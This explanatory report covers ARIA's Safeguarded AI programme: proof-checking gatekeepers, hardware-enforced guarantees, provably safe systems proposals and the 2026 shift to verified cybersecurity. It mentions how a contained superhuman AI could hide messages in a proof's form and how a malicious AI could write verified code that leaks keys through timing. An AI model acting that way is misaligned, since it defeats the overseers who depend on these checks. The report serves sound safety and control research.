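The proof itself may be dangerous, because a correct proof can take many forms and a superhuman AI system could hide a message in its choice of form. Dalrymple proposed checking the proof inside the containment system and releasing only the solution, ideally one that the proof shows to be the only correct answer. If people feared that the AI had corrupted the checker, they could send encrypted copies of the proof to five computing clusters around the world. Each cluster would run a different checker in a sealed environment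 and then destroy its copy. Rival countries could host some of these clusters, which would give each country a reason to believe the result without anyone reading the proof.

Certificates cover only the systems that a party declares. A country could submit valid proofs for a hundred controllers while training an unrestricted system in a secret data centre, and checking the certificates would not detect it. In the game, this is a switch from the safe strategy to the mainstream one.

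Dalrymple's answer was a separate proposal for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" in AI chips. A secure processor beside the chip would check whether each large computation followed the current rules and block any that did not. Because the data could stay on the machine, countries would not have to let foreigners monitor their computing. The processor would never interfere with small computations.

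If sensors inside the server's case detected an attempt to open it, the chip would burn out millions of tiny fuses and stop working. The parties would still have to inspect the factories that make advanced AI chips to confirm that every chip included the safeguards, but there are few such factories.

This would deal with undeclared systems much better than certificates can, as long as nobody can defeat the hardware. Dalrymple thought about 20 highly skilled engineers could put the design together in 12 to 18 months, but he called it an open question whether it could withstand tampering by a state. In his picture of success, most of the world's computing power would have the safeguards in 10 years. The whole restriction lasts 10 years in the game's central case, so an agreement that started immediately could end just as the hardware became common.

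Dalrymple listed modest first steps towards cooperation by ARIA itself: joint workshops, research visits, working groups and arrangements to share information, particularly with countries exempt from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, Britain's security vetting for foreign researchers. China is not exempt, so these steps were better suited to building trust among allies than between the main rivals.

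### Would the checking end?

In the thesis, the restriction on superhuman AI is temporary, but Dalrymple gives no end date for the assurance mechanism. The mechanism will probably last longer than the restriction, because the defences would themselves be guaranteed systems and people would depend on them most after releasing superhuman agents. For example, a certified system that screens the air for pathogens would need its certificate renewed when its sensors or software changed.

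In the game, with a 10-year restriction and an interim value share of 16.9%, cooperation stays stable even if permanent checks follow, as long as those checks cost less than about a quarter of AI's value each year. Certificates for defensive systems alone would probably cost far less than that, but a permanent obligation to certify every superhuman system might not.

It is also uncertain when the restriction would end. Dalrymple said that he didn't think of the agreement as buying time or as a pause. The parties would promise that, for a set number of years, they would not deploy AI without a commensurate level of safety. They would then re-evaluate, but this approach doesn't guarantee that they would lift the restriction.

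The players can also reconsider earlier, although the matrix models only one choice. If the work on defences stays on schedule, leaving becomes less tempting each year because the remaining wait gets shorter. But if the defences are still 15 years away after eight years of work, and the guaranteed systems yield only 5% of the value, α is 0.49 and cooperation is no longer stable. The formula excludes past waiting, so a delay could cause an agreement to collapse even if nobody had cheated.

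With the proposed hardware, the parties could write an end date into the chips. Dalrymple wanted the rules to work like a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically. A quorum of the parties could change the rules, and rules could also change automatically on a fixed date. Much would then depend on the default, because a minority could keep the restriction in force long after the defences were ready if lifting it required a quorum, or let it lapse before they were ready if extending it required one. Dalrymple left such details to later negotiations because he thought governments did not yet know enough to settle them.

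## How far the programme's advocates would extend verified AI

Outside ARIA, people close to the programme have proposed both narrower and much wider uses of verified AI than the agreement in the 2024 thesis. Dalrymple published the earliest of these in 2022 under the name davidad. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* outlines how a coalition could build one powerful AI system to help end the "acute risk period", roughly the years in which AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe. He wrote in March 2024 that his ARIA thesis had made the draft largely outdated.

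Tegmark and Omohundro proposed the widest coverage in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), using hardware that will not run any program without a proof of safety. In 2024 they wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple, Bengio, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a dozen others. Ammann, a contributing author, defended the approach less than a year later in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

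| Proposal | Which AI systems need a check | What the check applies to | Who writes the specification | When the requirement ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davidad | One "transformative" system | Its top-level policy | Stakeholders, who bargain and vote | The policy runs for "some number of decades" |
| Tegmark and Omohundro | Everything on "sufficiently powerful hardware" | Code, and dangerous physical actions | Humans, to standards "agreed upon by society" | No end given |
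| Dalrymple and colleagues | Those above "some risk or capability thresholds" | The AI system or its output | Ideally society, by "collective deliberation" | No end given |
| *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* | Those in a middle band of capability | The AI system's output | Ideally society | No end given |

### Which systems would need a proof

The 2022 plan would cover the fewest AI systems but perhaps have the largest effects. The coalition would verify a single top-level policy, the rule by which the AI system chooses what to do. After deployment, the system would build "planetary-scale infrastructure" and delegate detailed work to many short-lived, narrower policies. Other developers would not have to verify anything. In his replies to readers, davidad described the system as a defence against dangerous AI, but he left open what it would do about a rival who built such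 AI anyway.

Dalrymple and colleagues instead propose that developers of AI systems above certain thresholds should have to supply evidence that justifies high confidence in the systems' safety. They don't set the thresholds, but they refer to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels as they stood at the time, in which Level 3 covered systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They expect guarantees based on a world model to become increasingly critical from Level 3 onwards, but they don't ask for proofs for every AI system.

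Ammann limits her aim to AI systems that could greatly help a rogue actor cause large-scale harm but are "not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles". This upper limit on capability makes sense, because a world model built on known physics cannot cover unknown effects.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't accept this limit. They write that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". This is true of mathematics, but a proof about a machine also assumes that the model of the machine's physics is right. The 2024 paper, which both men co-wrote, gives a partial answer: the specification can require the system to stay within conditions where current theories are known to be accurate. That excludes exotic conditions, such as extreme energies, but it doesn't help if a superhuman AI finds an unknown effect under ordinary conditions.

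### Hardware that refuses unproven code

Tegmark and Omohundro would use computer chips to make coverage nearly universal. They start from proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a given specification. George Necula proposed it in the 1990s for simple properties, such as never treating one type of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to find proofs of much harder properties.

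Suppose someone downloads an open-source AI model and tries to run it in a data centre. Before the program starts, a checker compares its proof with the chip's specification. The checker for MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, is only about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. The program runs only if it has a valid proof, and the operating system stores the result so that it need not check the same program again.

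The hardware could also let a regulator keep control afterwards. A chip might need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, which the regulator would issue to approved projects. If the regulator stopped issuing them, every AI system that depended on them would halt. If someone tampered with the chip, it would erase the cryptographic keys it needs to work.

Tegmark and Omohundro would give dangerous machines a similar safeguard, called a provable contract, in which secure hardware checks an action against formal rules before the machine carries it out. In their example, terrorists want to design a virus with AI, have a laboratory make it, and spread it with drones. The data centre would not run an uncertified AI model, the DNA synthesiser would not make the virus, and the drones would not fly. The attackers would have to defeat several checks, although one flaw in a shared proof checker could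 let them bypass them all.

A legal mandate would make this coverage universal by requiring "all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware" to ensure that their hardware ran only code with a proof of compliance. A developer who refused to join ARIA's proposed agreement could carry on as before. Under the mandate, that developer would have to find a chip that would run a program without a proof. Taken literally, the mandate also covers software unrelated to AI. A weather-forecasting program on the same chip would need a proof, though probably an easy one, since Tegmark and Omohundro want specifications to be proportionate to the risk.

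The programme's advocates would first extend verified AI to nuclear weapons and biological laboratories. They would then extend it to the graphics processors that run advanced AI, the factories that make them, and their supply chains. Finally, they see benefits in using the technology "throughout society". Covering computing would still take years because the chips already in use lack the necessary checker.

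A review of the paper on the blog Bayesian Investor (2023) called the strategy plausible. The reviewer worried most that nobody could train new AI on such hardware, because a neural network in training is an unproven program. One way round this would be to prove that nothing can leave the training run except through the checker, but developers would then struggle to find out why a network had failed, since they could not freely test it. The reviewer still gave the strategy about a 50% chance of significantly reducing the risk from AI if the world coordinated to require it.

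### Checking the network, the code or the answer

The advocates disagree about what to formally verify. In 2022, davidad wanted to verify the trained policy itself. He wrote that a model-checker (a program that tests whether a system can ever break a formal rule) "works with the entire network, not just the most interpretable parts".

Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of large neural networks are too messy to verify. In their proposal, neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI would then rewrite these as ordinary code that is easier to verify, so deployed systems "will generally not be neural networks". They argue that nothing need be lost in the rewriting, because neural networks are powerful because of how well they learn, and a trained network is just one way of running a calculation.

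Tegmark has since worked on the rewriting step. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI could produce verified code with a success rate of 82% in Dafny, a language built for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These results are encouraging for programs that already have a formal specification, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone can turn everything a large language model knows into ordinary code. Tegmark conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows as networks become more intelligent, which would make the most dangerous systems easier to control. If he is wrong, his approach would rule out using the most capable networks.

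Ammann wants to check the AI system's answers. She largely agreed with Hatfield-Dodds, who had objected in his talk that the weights of large models are "completely intractable to reason about", but replied that the approach does not try to prove things about them. In the discussion below her post, Omohundro likewise described the gatekeeper as sitting between the AI system and the world and checking each solution and its proof.

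The 2024 position paper allows both proofs about the network itself and checks on each of its answers. A proof about the network, like certification before deployment, covers all its later decisions, but a new version needs a new proof. Checking each answer takes more proofs but lets engineers replace the network whenever they like.

Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal allows proofs of safety in advance or in real time, and an approved program would not need a new proof each time it ran. Readers have sometimes overstated such claims. The Decoder, for example, summarised the proposal as requiring AI to provide a mathematical proof of safety "at each step".

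The programme's advocates are partly responsible for Dickson's mistaken impression that they promise failure rates of zero. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) told an audience that he wanted harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics". His paper with Omohundro is more cautious in its details. It lists reliable sensors as an unsolved problem and calls for proofs that the probability of bad outcomes is below stated limits.

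### Grades of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of the world model, the specification and the verifier on separate scales, according to how much safety each version would give if it worked. The scales have different lengths, so level 5 is the highest for world models but the middle for verifiers.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
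| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges use their intuition | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | AI generates causal models, and people test it against known ones | Plain language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Tests with random variations |
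| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise its concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
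| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same coverage, with likely failures first |
| 8 | | | A known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A proved upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The testing that AI developers mostly do falls between levels 1 and 5 of the verifier scale. The paper requires level 8 or above for strong guarantees. Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because people only have to understand the checker.

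One system can mix levels. A reservoir's world model could use verified physics (level 4) for the gates and audited hydrology (level 3) for the rainfall. Models of people would usually be weaker.

In Bengio's own proposal, Cautious Scientist AI, neural networks would infer many possible theories from data and estimate how probable each one is. These estimates would become more accurate with more computation. The resulting world model would be at level 2, or at level 4 if the theories passed further checks. The models Dalrymple planned at ARIA, in which people review every change, would be at about level 3.

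### From translating code to managing the climate

The 2024 paper gives eight examples of what guaranteed AI could do, which it describes as ranging from nearly practical to very ambitious. The first is translating a program from C, an older language prone to security flaws, into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain listed flaws. The world model needs to cover only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do.

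Later examples in the list are self-driving cars, household robots, medical diagnosis and DNA screening. The last is an AI system that proposes ways to cool the planet. Its specification is a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem, and its world model has to predict how the climate would respond to each intervention.

The programme's advocates say that engineers routinely write safety specifications for automated controllers, but that the work gets harder as a system's setting becomes more open-ended. They cannot yet say, for instance, how to formalise a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. They expect better AI to help by suggesting and criticising specifications and by finding cases where two versions conflict. They also expect early uses to be worthwhile even if the ambitious ones fail. A remote off-switch that provably works, for example, would be useful without a complete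 definition of harm.

The examples range from easy to hard, but it is less clear how solving the easy problems would help solve the hard ones. Translating a thousand C programs would improve the tools for finding proofs, but it would not show how clouds respond to particles in the upper atmosphere. Ammann's route to wide use, through many separate narrow applications, does not depend on easy problems leading to solutions for hard ones.

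### Who would write the rules

davidad gives the most detailed procedure. AI assistants would help people express what they want in the world model's formal language, and would look for outcomes that meet the stated wishes but would horrify the people who stated them. A "bargaining solver" would then calculate how much each group gains from each candidate policy.

Suppose two groups would gain 8 and 2 points under policy A, 5 each under B, and 4 each under C. The solver rejects C because both groups prefer B. It needs another rule to choose between A and B. A common one, from the mathematician John Nash, picks the policy with the largest product of gains, which is B (25, against 16 for A). The groups would then decide whether to deploy the chosen policy, perhaps by a weighted majority vote. The proposal leaves open which bargaining rule to use and how many votes each group would have.

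In his view, the specification only had to limit the worst outcomes and guarantee a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to keep their previous standard of living. He did not want it to include every human value.

Tegmark and Omohundro also want people to write the specifications, with AI helping to ensure that nothing is missing. "Meta-contracts" would control who could change the rules, for example by fixing a voting procedure. The highest meta-contract could contain basic human values that every other contract had to respect, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that technical safety will not be enough if the first company to build superintelligence captures its national government. They call for research on governance that can resist capture, which is reasonable but leaves the problem open. The Future of Life Institute's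 interview *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023) runs for more than an hour and a half, and its segment on the risks of totalitarianism lasts about two and a half minutes.

The choice of safety rule matters a great deal in DNA synthesis. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI would not produce biochemical designs unless they were "provably safe for humans". Omohundro later said that a biosafety board would keep a list of permitted sequences and the machine would provably make nothing else; they had never meant an automatic test of which sequences are safe. Proving that a machine keeps to a list is far easier than proving that a sequence is safe, but every new sequence has to wait for the board. The 2024 paper suggests machines that cannot make certain pathogens. This rule would let researchers work freely but could miss a new virus.

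An appendix to the 2024 paper defines an action as harmful if it causes an outcome worse than a default level when another action would have led to a better outcome. The definition takes the default as given, so someone still has to choose it. Suppose an AI system recommends a treatment that leaves a patient at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another treatment would have reached 0.9. The recommendation is harmless if the default is 0.5 and harmful if it is 0.7. A patient group and a hospital could agree on every medical fact but choose different defaults, and so disagree about whether the AI system had harmed the patient.

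### What expires, and what does not

Only the 2022 plan has a time limit. The coalition would set the top-level policy to run for some decades, to give people time to work on a more ambitious form of alignment without locking them in. davidad called the system a stop-gap and did not want humanity to "defer to" it forever. He would have preferred AI systems that people could trust as "virtuous moral agents", but feared nobody would learn to build them in time.

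Tegmark and Omohundro suggest expiry dates for individual AI programs but none for the requirement itself. They also want to use provable contracts to solve ordinary social problems, such as companies imposing costs on others. People would still want those contracts after the danger from AI had passed. The 2024 paper compares its standards to those for aircraft and nuclear plants, which have no planned end either.

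Its authors do let certificates expire. A system could run for a limited period and then shut down or move to a safe mode unless it passed verification again. They give a simple formula that shows why the length of the period matters. Suppose a proof shows that a system will stay safe for n steps, and the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step. Then

```
P[ the system really stays safe for n steps ]  ≥  (1 − ε)^n
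```

If ε is one in a million and each step takes ten minutes, a day has 144 steps and the probability that the system stays safe all day is at least 99.986%. Over a year, which has 52,560 steps, that minimum falls to about 94.9%.

Renewing the certificate every day improves the yearly figure only if the engineers use each renewal to correct the model with new data. Otherwise, 365 days at 99.986% still come to about 94.9%. A shorter period also makes the proof easier to find and limits how long a mistake can go unnoticed.

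### Objections to checking everything

Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only guaranteed path to controllable AI. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They reason that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find.

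The theorem guarantees that a proof exists, but not that anyone can find it. A graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory has about 2 to the power of 640 billion possible states, far too many to examine, and there may be no proof short enough to write down. A regulator who received no proof could not tell a dangerous program from a safe one that was hard to verify, so a universal proof requirement would block both. Tegmark and Omohundro accept "a fair amount of inconvenience" and possibly large costs, and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. That is a fair reply about the cost to the world, but it doesn't explain why each company or country would pay its share.

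Both men also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which makes a more modest claim. It states that the approach "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees and recommends a mix of methods that includes ordinary testing.

Small AI models are a problem for any rule based on powerful hardware. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Omohundro wrote that models small enough for a phone might soon be able to cause harm. He proposed protecting the infrastructure they could attack. This moves the check from the AI system to its possible targets, so society would have to identify every dangerous machine in advance. That looks feasible for DNA synthesisers but would be much harder for ordinary computers, which an attacker can use in ways their owners never considered.

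Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the advocates drafted the 2024 paper, and they offered him co-authorship, but he objected to their claims about scope. He complained that they describe the approach as suited to closed, well-understood fields when they discuss its feasibility, but as necessary for current or near-future AI in general when they argue for its importance. He accepted that different people often make the two arguments.

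They can be consistent if developers contain the most capable AI and release only its verifiable answers. Ammann proposes something close to this, which would let narrow proofs help control very general systems. It would also mean giving up every use of those systems that nobody can specify, including conversation. Another commenter asked her to say so directly if that was the plan, and to estimate the "fraction of economically valuable work" that would remain. Nobody in the discussion offered a figure.

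## The 2026 thesis: verified cybersecurity in place of an agreement

ARIA cancelled the strand that would have built an AI system for finding proofs while the programme's advocates were debating how widely to require them. Within six months, ARIA had also dropped the next round of work on grids and supply chains, and Ammann had stopped counting on an international agreement.

### From November 2025 to May 2026

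The machine-learning strand was well advanced when it ended. ARIA had invited up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals, and had issued its call for the main phase on 25 June 2025. According to ARIA, a single non-profit organisation with strong governance and security would have won £18m.

Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not select nobody. The technology officer asked why they didn't stop, and the chief executive agreed during a call soon afterwards. In ARIA's interview of 28 November 2025, Dalrymple explained that frontier models were gaining the necessary abilities anyway. Each of the last four or five models had been more capable than he expected, and tests by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had shown the same trend.

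This was a good reason not to pay for something that AI companies would probably build themselves. But the strand was also meant to show that a controller with proven bounds could outperform uncertified ones. Better frontier models make such a controller easier to build, but they don't show that it would perform better.

The cancellation also ended the plan to guard these methods against misuse by keeping them inside one secure institution. Dalrymple now hoped that AI companies would use the programme's open-source tools to train their models, since verifying a firewall is a hard problem whose solutions can be checked reliably. Models that got better at proofs this way would make the tools more useful. The methods could still be misused, but ARIA can't contain an ability that the companies are developing themselves.

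Early in 2026 ARIA moved its application funding to cybersecurity because it had concluded from events that developers would not keep the most dangerous models off the open market. The first applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way of releasing powerful AI, in which customers would get a certified system for one job instead of a chat service that accepts any request. This would reduce misuse only if people could not get an equally capable model without a gatekeeper. A certified grid controller would still be useful to the grid, but it would not prevent the misuse of such models.

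When ARIA cancelled the first strand, it said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged, but by May 2026 the vision had changed too. Ammann wrote that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely" and that the programme would instead try to speed up improvements in societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and failures.

### Resilience as the aim

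Ammann gives no evidence for her judgement about consensus. But the new aim has a practical advantage, because a hospital that installs a verified component is better protected whatever anyone else does. In the game behind the 2024 agreement, by contrast, players should choose safe development only if they are fairly sure that their rivals will too.

Dalrymple had already moved in this direction. In January 2026, while still programme director, he told the Guardian that people could not assume advanced AI systems would be reliable. He thought the science to make them reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure, and that the next best thing was to control and limit the damage.

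This is not an argument against gatekeepers, which were designed for AI that nobody can rely on. But a gatekeeper for a power grid needs years of modelling, and Dalrymple doubted that there was enough time. In November he had given the same reason for turning to information technology, saying that shorter timelines required an earlier impact and that feedback comes much faster in software. His forecast is a personal judgement, and he put no probability on it. Ammann is less definite and treats it as an open question whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". She accepts that the answer affects how much AI can help with proofs.

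Ammann's thesis describes three ways the programme could have an effect. *Direct impact* comes from the teams ARIA funds, which produce verified systems that users can compare with what they have now. *Ecosystem impact* comes later, if the toolkit makes proofs cheap enough that researchers and companies build applications ARIA didn't fund. She expects the most consequential applications to be among these. *Discursive impact* is a change in what engineers, regulators and standards bodies believe is achievable, once they have seen guaranteed systems at work.

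Only the aim of discursive impact remains from the 2024 plan to build scientific consensus for an agreement. Ammann hopes demonstrations will change what other people attempt, but she names no treaty or rule that should follow.

The programme finishes at the end of 2027, so most of the ecosystem impact would have to come after the funding stops. If a team proves a firewall correct in 2027 and its encryption method needs replacing two years later, somebody will have to change the code, repair the proof and convince every user that the new certificate matches the new version. Ammann lists maintaining the open-source tools among her unsolved problems, including who will write the documentation, set the standards and govern the project. seL4, a verified operating-system kernel that a foundation now looks after, is a precedent, but one kernel is much easier to maintain than a toolkit for modelling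 many kinds of system.

She also uses "stewardship" for a broader worry, that institutions could adopt the technology and lose the channels through which people restrain them. For example, a water company might replace its control-room staff with verified automation. Every component could meet its specification, but nobody would be left to refuse a bad order. Ammann asks what would keep such systems accountable and open to challenge, and doesn't yet have an answer.

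She has a more immediate question about 2027, which is whether progress will justify another call for applications outside cybersecurity.

### A firewall for a pumping station

In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to secure point-to-point connections over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to have dedicated wires for these connections. Many now use the internet, where more and more people can attack them with the help of AI. Dalrymple gave only this outline, so the details in the following example are illustrative.

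Suppose a water company's control room sends commands to a pumping station 30 miles away. The company puts a small computer, called a gateway, at each end of the link, and everything that arrives at the station from the internet has to go through the gateway there. The specification could be:

```
for every sequence of packets that an attacker could send:

   the gateway passes on message m
      ⇒   the control room sent m to this station,
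          the gateway has not passed on m before,
          and m is on the list of permitted commands
```

The first condition relies on cryptography. The two gateways share a secret key, and the control room's gateway uses it to calculate a tag for each message. The station's gateway repeats the calculation and discards any message whose tag is wrong. If an attacker without the key can do no better than guess a 128-bit tag, each guess has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of being right. An attacker who made a billion guesses a second for a century would have about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of getting a forged message through.

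That is far smaller than any limit in the grid example, and it doesn't require a model of the weather or the customers. An attacker can send only strings of bits, and the proof covers every possible string. The model of the environment is therefore complete for everything that arrives over the link, whereas a model of a river or a hospital's orders can't be complete.

The second condition stops an attacker from resending a genuine command recorded earlier. Each message carries a serial number, and the gateway stores the highest number it has passed on and rejects any message whose number isn't higher. The stored number never goes down, so once message 41 has gone through, the gateway rejects any copy of it.

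This argument is correct only if the gateway never loses the number. Suppose it passes on message 41 and then loses power before saving "41" to permanent memory. When it restarts, it will accept a copy of the message. If it saves the number first and loses power before passing the message on, the command is lost but nobody can replay it. The second order is safer. A test would reveal the difference only if it cut the power between the two steps, whereas a proof covers every moment, provided the model includes power failures.

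The third condition is easy to prove because the proof only has to show that the gateway correctly compares each message with the list. But engineers have to decide what belongs on that list, which is hard. A short list might contain "start pump", "stop pump" and "report pressure".

The team would then have to prove that the gateway's actual code follows the specification, including when it receives malformed packets meant to crash it or take it over. The specification doesn't guarantee that messages will arrive, because an attacker can always cut the cable or flood the link with junk traffic. The pumping station therefore needs a simple local controller that keeps the water safe while the link is down, like the backup controller on the grid.

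Even with a perfect proof, the company still has to trust several things:

- the processor, and the compiler that turns the code into machine instructions, unless somebody has verified the compiler too
- the secrecy of the keys and the mathematics of the encryption
- the proof checker
- the absence of another way in, such as an engineer's infected laptop plugged in at the station
- the people and computers in the control room

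The control room is probably the largest gap. If an attacker steals an operator's login and orders all the pumps to stop, the message is genuine, new and on the list, so the gateway passes it on. The company could add a rule against stopping every pump at once. But whether stopping them is dangerous depends on reservoir levels and demand, and a rule that took those into account would need a world model of the water system, which would start to turn the firewall into a gatekeeper.

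### The helicopter that held out

Ammann and Dalrymple both base their case for verified software on HACMS, the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

One of its main components was the seL4 microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, and a microkernel is a kernel designed to do as little as possible. seL4 keeps programs in separate compartments, shares out processor time and passes messages between them. A program in one compartment can affect another only if it holds a token that grants access, and programs cannot forge these tokens.

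In *seL4*, Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C always behave as an abstract specification allows. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware and 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Proving it correct took 11, plus about nine more for general tools and libraries. The whole proof came to some 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C. They expected that proving a similar kernel correct would take about six person-years now that the tools existed.

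HACMS used seL4 to protect much larger systems, as Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) describe in *The HACMS program*. One was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The engineers put its software into separate compartments rather than trying to verify all of it, and left an ordinary, unverified Linux system in one of them.

A red team then started with control of the Linux compartment, as if its first break-in had already succeeded. Over six weeks, the attackers could crash their own compartment but could not escape it or interfere with the flight. The separation also held during an in-flight attack with pilots on board.

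This is strong evidence, because the attackers started inside the system and knew how it worked. It also shows that a small verified component can protect a lot of ordinary code, which matters because nobody will rewrite all the software in a helicopter or a water company. The time limit weakens the evidence, since a hostile state can spend years on a target.

The seL4 proof also doesn't cover everything a determined attacker could try. It treats the hardware as correct and does not cover leaks through timing. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws that make many processors leak secrets through small differences in timing, and a better proof of the same statement would not have helped against them.

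### How much work AI removes

The effort needed for a proof has historically grown quickly with the size of the system, but Ammann expects AI to change this. She cites a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. Epoch AI estimated that the job would take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

That result is about writing software, so it shows how fast the problem is growing rather than how close anyone is to solving it. The seL4 team verified about 790 lines of code per person-year. At the same rate, 16,000 lines would take about 20 person-years.

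Google DeepMind's work on Signal is better evidence for the proofs themselves. But its AI agents covered selected properties of parts of the protocol, while Klein and colleagues proved that a whole kernel follows its specification, so the two efforts are hard to compare. Tegmark also reported a success rate about three times as high in Dafny as in Lean, so the saving may depend a great deal on the language and on how much of the proof its tools fill in automatically.

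AI could plausibly make proofs take many times less work, but people would still have to decide what to prove. Ammann accepts this, and expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proof search improves. If the water company's engineers forget about power failures, a better AI system will only prove the wrong statement sooner. She is therefore funding tools that find hidden assumptions and edge cases for people to review. Such tools could suggest the possibility of a power failure, but the engineers would still need to recognise that it mattered.

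### Checking traffic and checking conduct

A firewall checks messages no matter who sends them, but a gatekeeper checks what one AI system does and works only if the people who run that system agree to use it or a law compels them to.

The cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026 shows why the difference matters. The attack forced the department to take some services offline, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI tools had enabled it, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The authorities had not yet determined who was responsible. A gatekeeper would have helped only if the attackers' own AI had been behind one, which attackers would be unlikely to accept. If a verified component had protected the route they used, it could have stopped them without anyone knowing who they were.

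But a firewall protects only one target. The same AI system could still write fraudulent emails, manipulate an engineer or help design a pathogen.

Some of the programme's current work falls between the two. ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects, with aims that range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Containment normally means running an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. A verified sandbox checks an AI system's actions, but only when the system tries to reach something outside the sandbox.

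| Safeguard | What it checks | Who has to adopt it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified firewall | Messages that reach a protected system | The owner of that system | Harmful commands from authorised senders, and other ways in |
| Verified sandbox | What an AI agent can reach | Whoever runs the agent | Harm done through permitted channels |
| Gatekeeper | The modelled effects of an AI system in one application | Whoever runs the AI system | Effects outside the model, and other uses of the same AI |

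Wide adoption of verified components would mostly not amount to gatekeeping. If every power station, hospital and phone network in Britain ran on verified software, the country would be much harder to attack. But nobody would have checked how any AI system behaves, so an AI controller with a valid login could still run the grid badly.

An important exception is how engineers would produce the components. If an AI system writes the firewall, and the water company installs the code only after a trusted program has checked the proof, the company is applying a gatekeeper's rule to the AI system's work. It has a specification, stated assumptions and a certificate, and it rejects any code that fails the check. This is close to the version Ammann defended in 2025, in which people contain the AI and check its answers.

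But this check ends when the code goes into service. The gateway then runs the approved program, and the AI system that wrote it has no further role. The check also covers only what the specification mentions, so a malicious AI system could write a firewall that meets every condition in the example but still leaks the company's key through the timing of its replies. The red team might catch this, which is one reason to attack a verified system as well as check its proof.

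A country could therefore have verified software everywhere but very few gatekeepers in operation. Spreading verified software that widely would also take a long time, since the components protect only the organisations that install them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes the same limitation in using AI to find software flaws. This protects key services only when their operators can identify the affected systems and deploy the fixes.

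### Sprints and red teams

ARIA's first call for verified cybersecurity ran from May 2026 to 1 July. The programme offered £20m and asked whether AI and formal methods were ready for a "Y2K-scale effort" to protect critical systems, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's call summary, *ARIA*, the programme planned to fund three to six Blue Teams to build and verify components ready for real use, and a separate Red Team to attack them. The Blue Teams must state which attackers they are defending against and what they assume.

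The teams work in eight-week sprints, and the red team attacks what they build in each one. The short cycle lets a team raise its ambitions when a better model comes out. It also deals with a weakness of proofs, which hold only under assumptions that attackers can violate. If the red team breaks a verified component, its builders learn which assumption was wrong while they can still fix it.

ARIA now accepts proposals from Blue Teams on a rolling basis. The latest cycle ran from 4 September to 31 October 2026, and ARIA was due to notify applicants of the result on 30 November. It expected to fund a few projects and reserved the right to fund none.

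A team that started in January 2027 would have time for six full sprints before the programme ends. With five people, that is about 4.6 person-years, less than half of what the seL4 proof took. The team could verify something as complex as seL4 in that time if AI cut the work by somewhat more than half, which looks achievable. Doing it in a single sprint would require AI to cut the work by a factor of about fourteen, and the team would still need time to design the component and find somebody willing to use it.

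ARIA judges applicants to the call partly on whether they could get their work deployed at large scale, through a new company, a partnership or a contribution to existing open-source software. Contributing to open-source software could spread a component fastest, because organisations that already use the software would get the verified version in an ordinary update.

### What MPs want developers to prove

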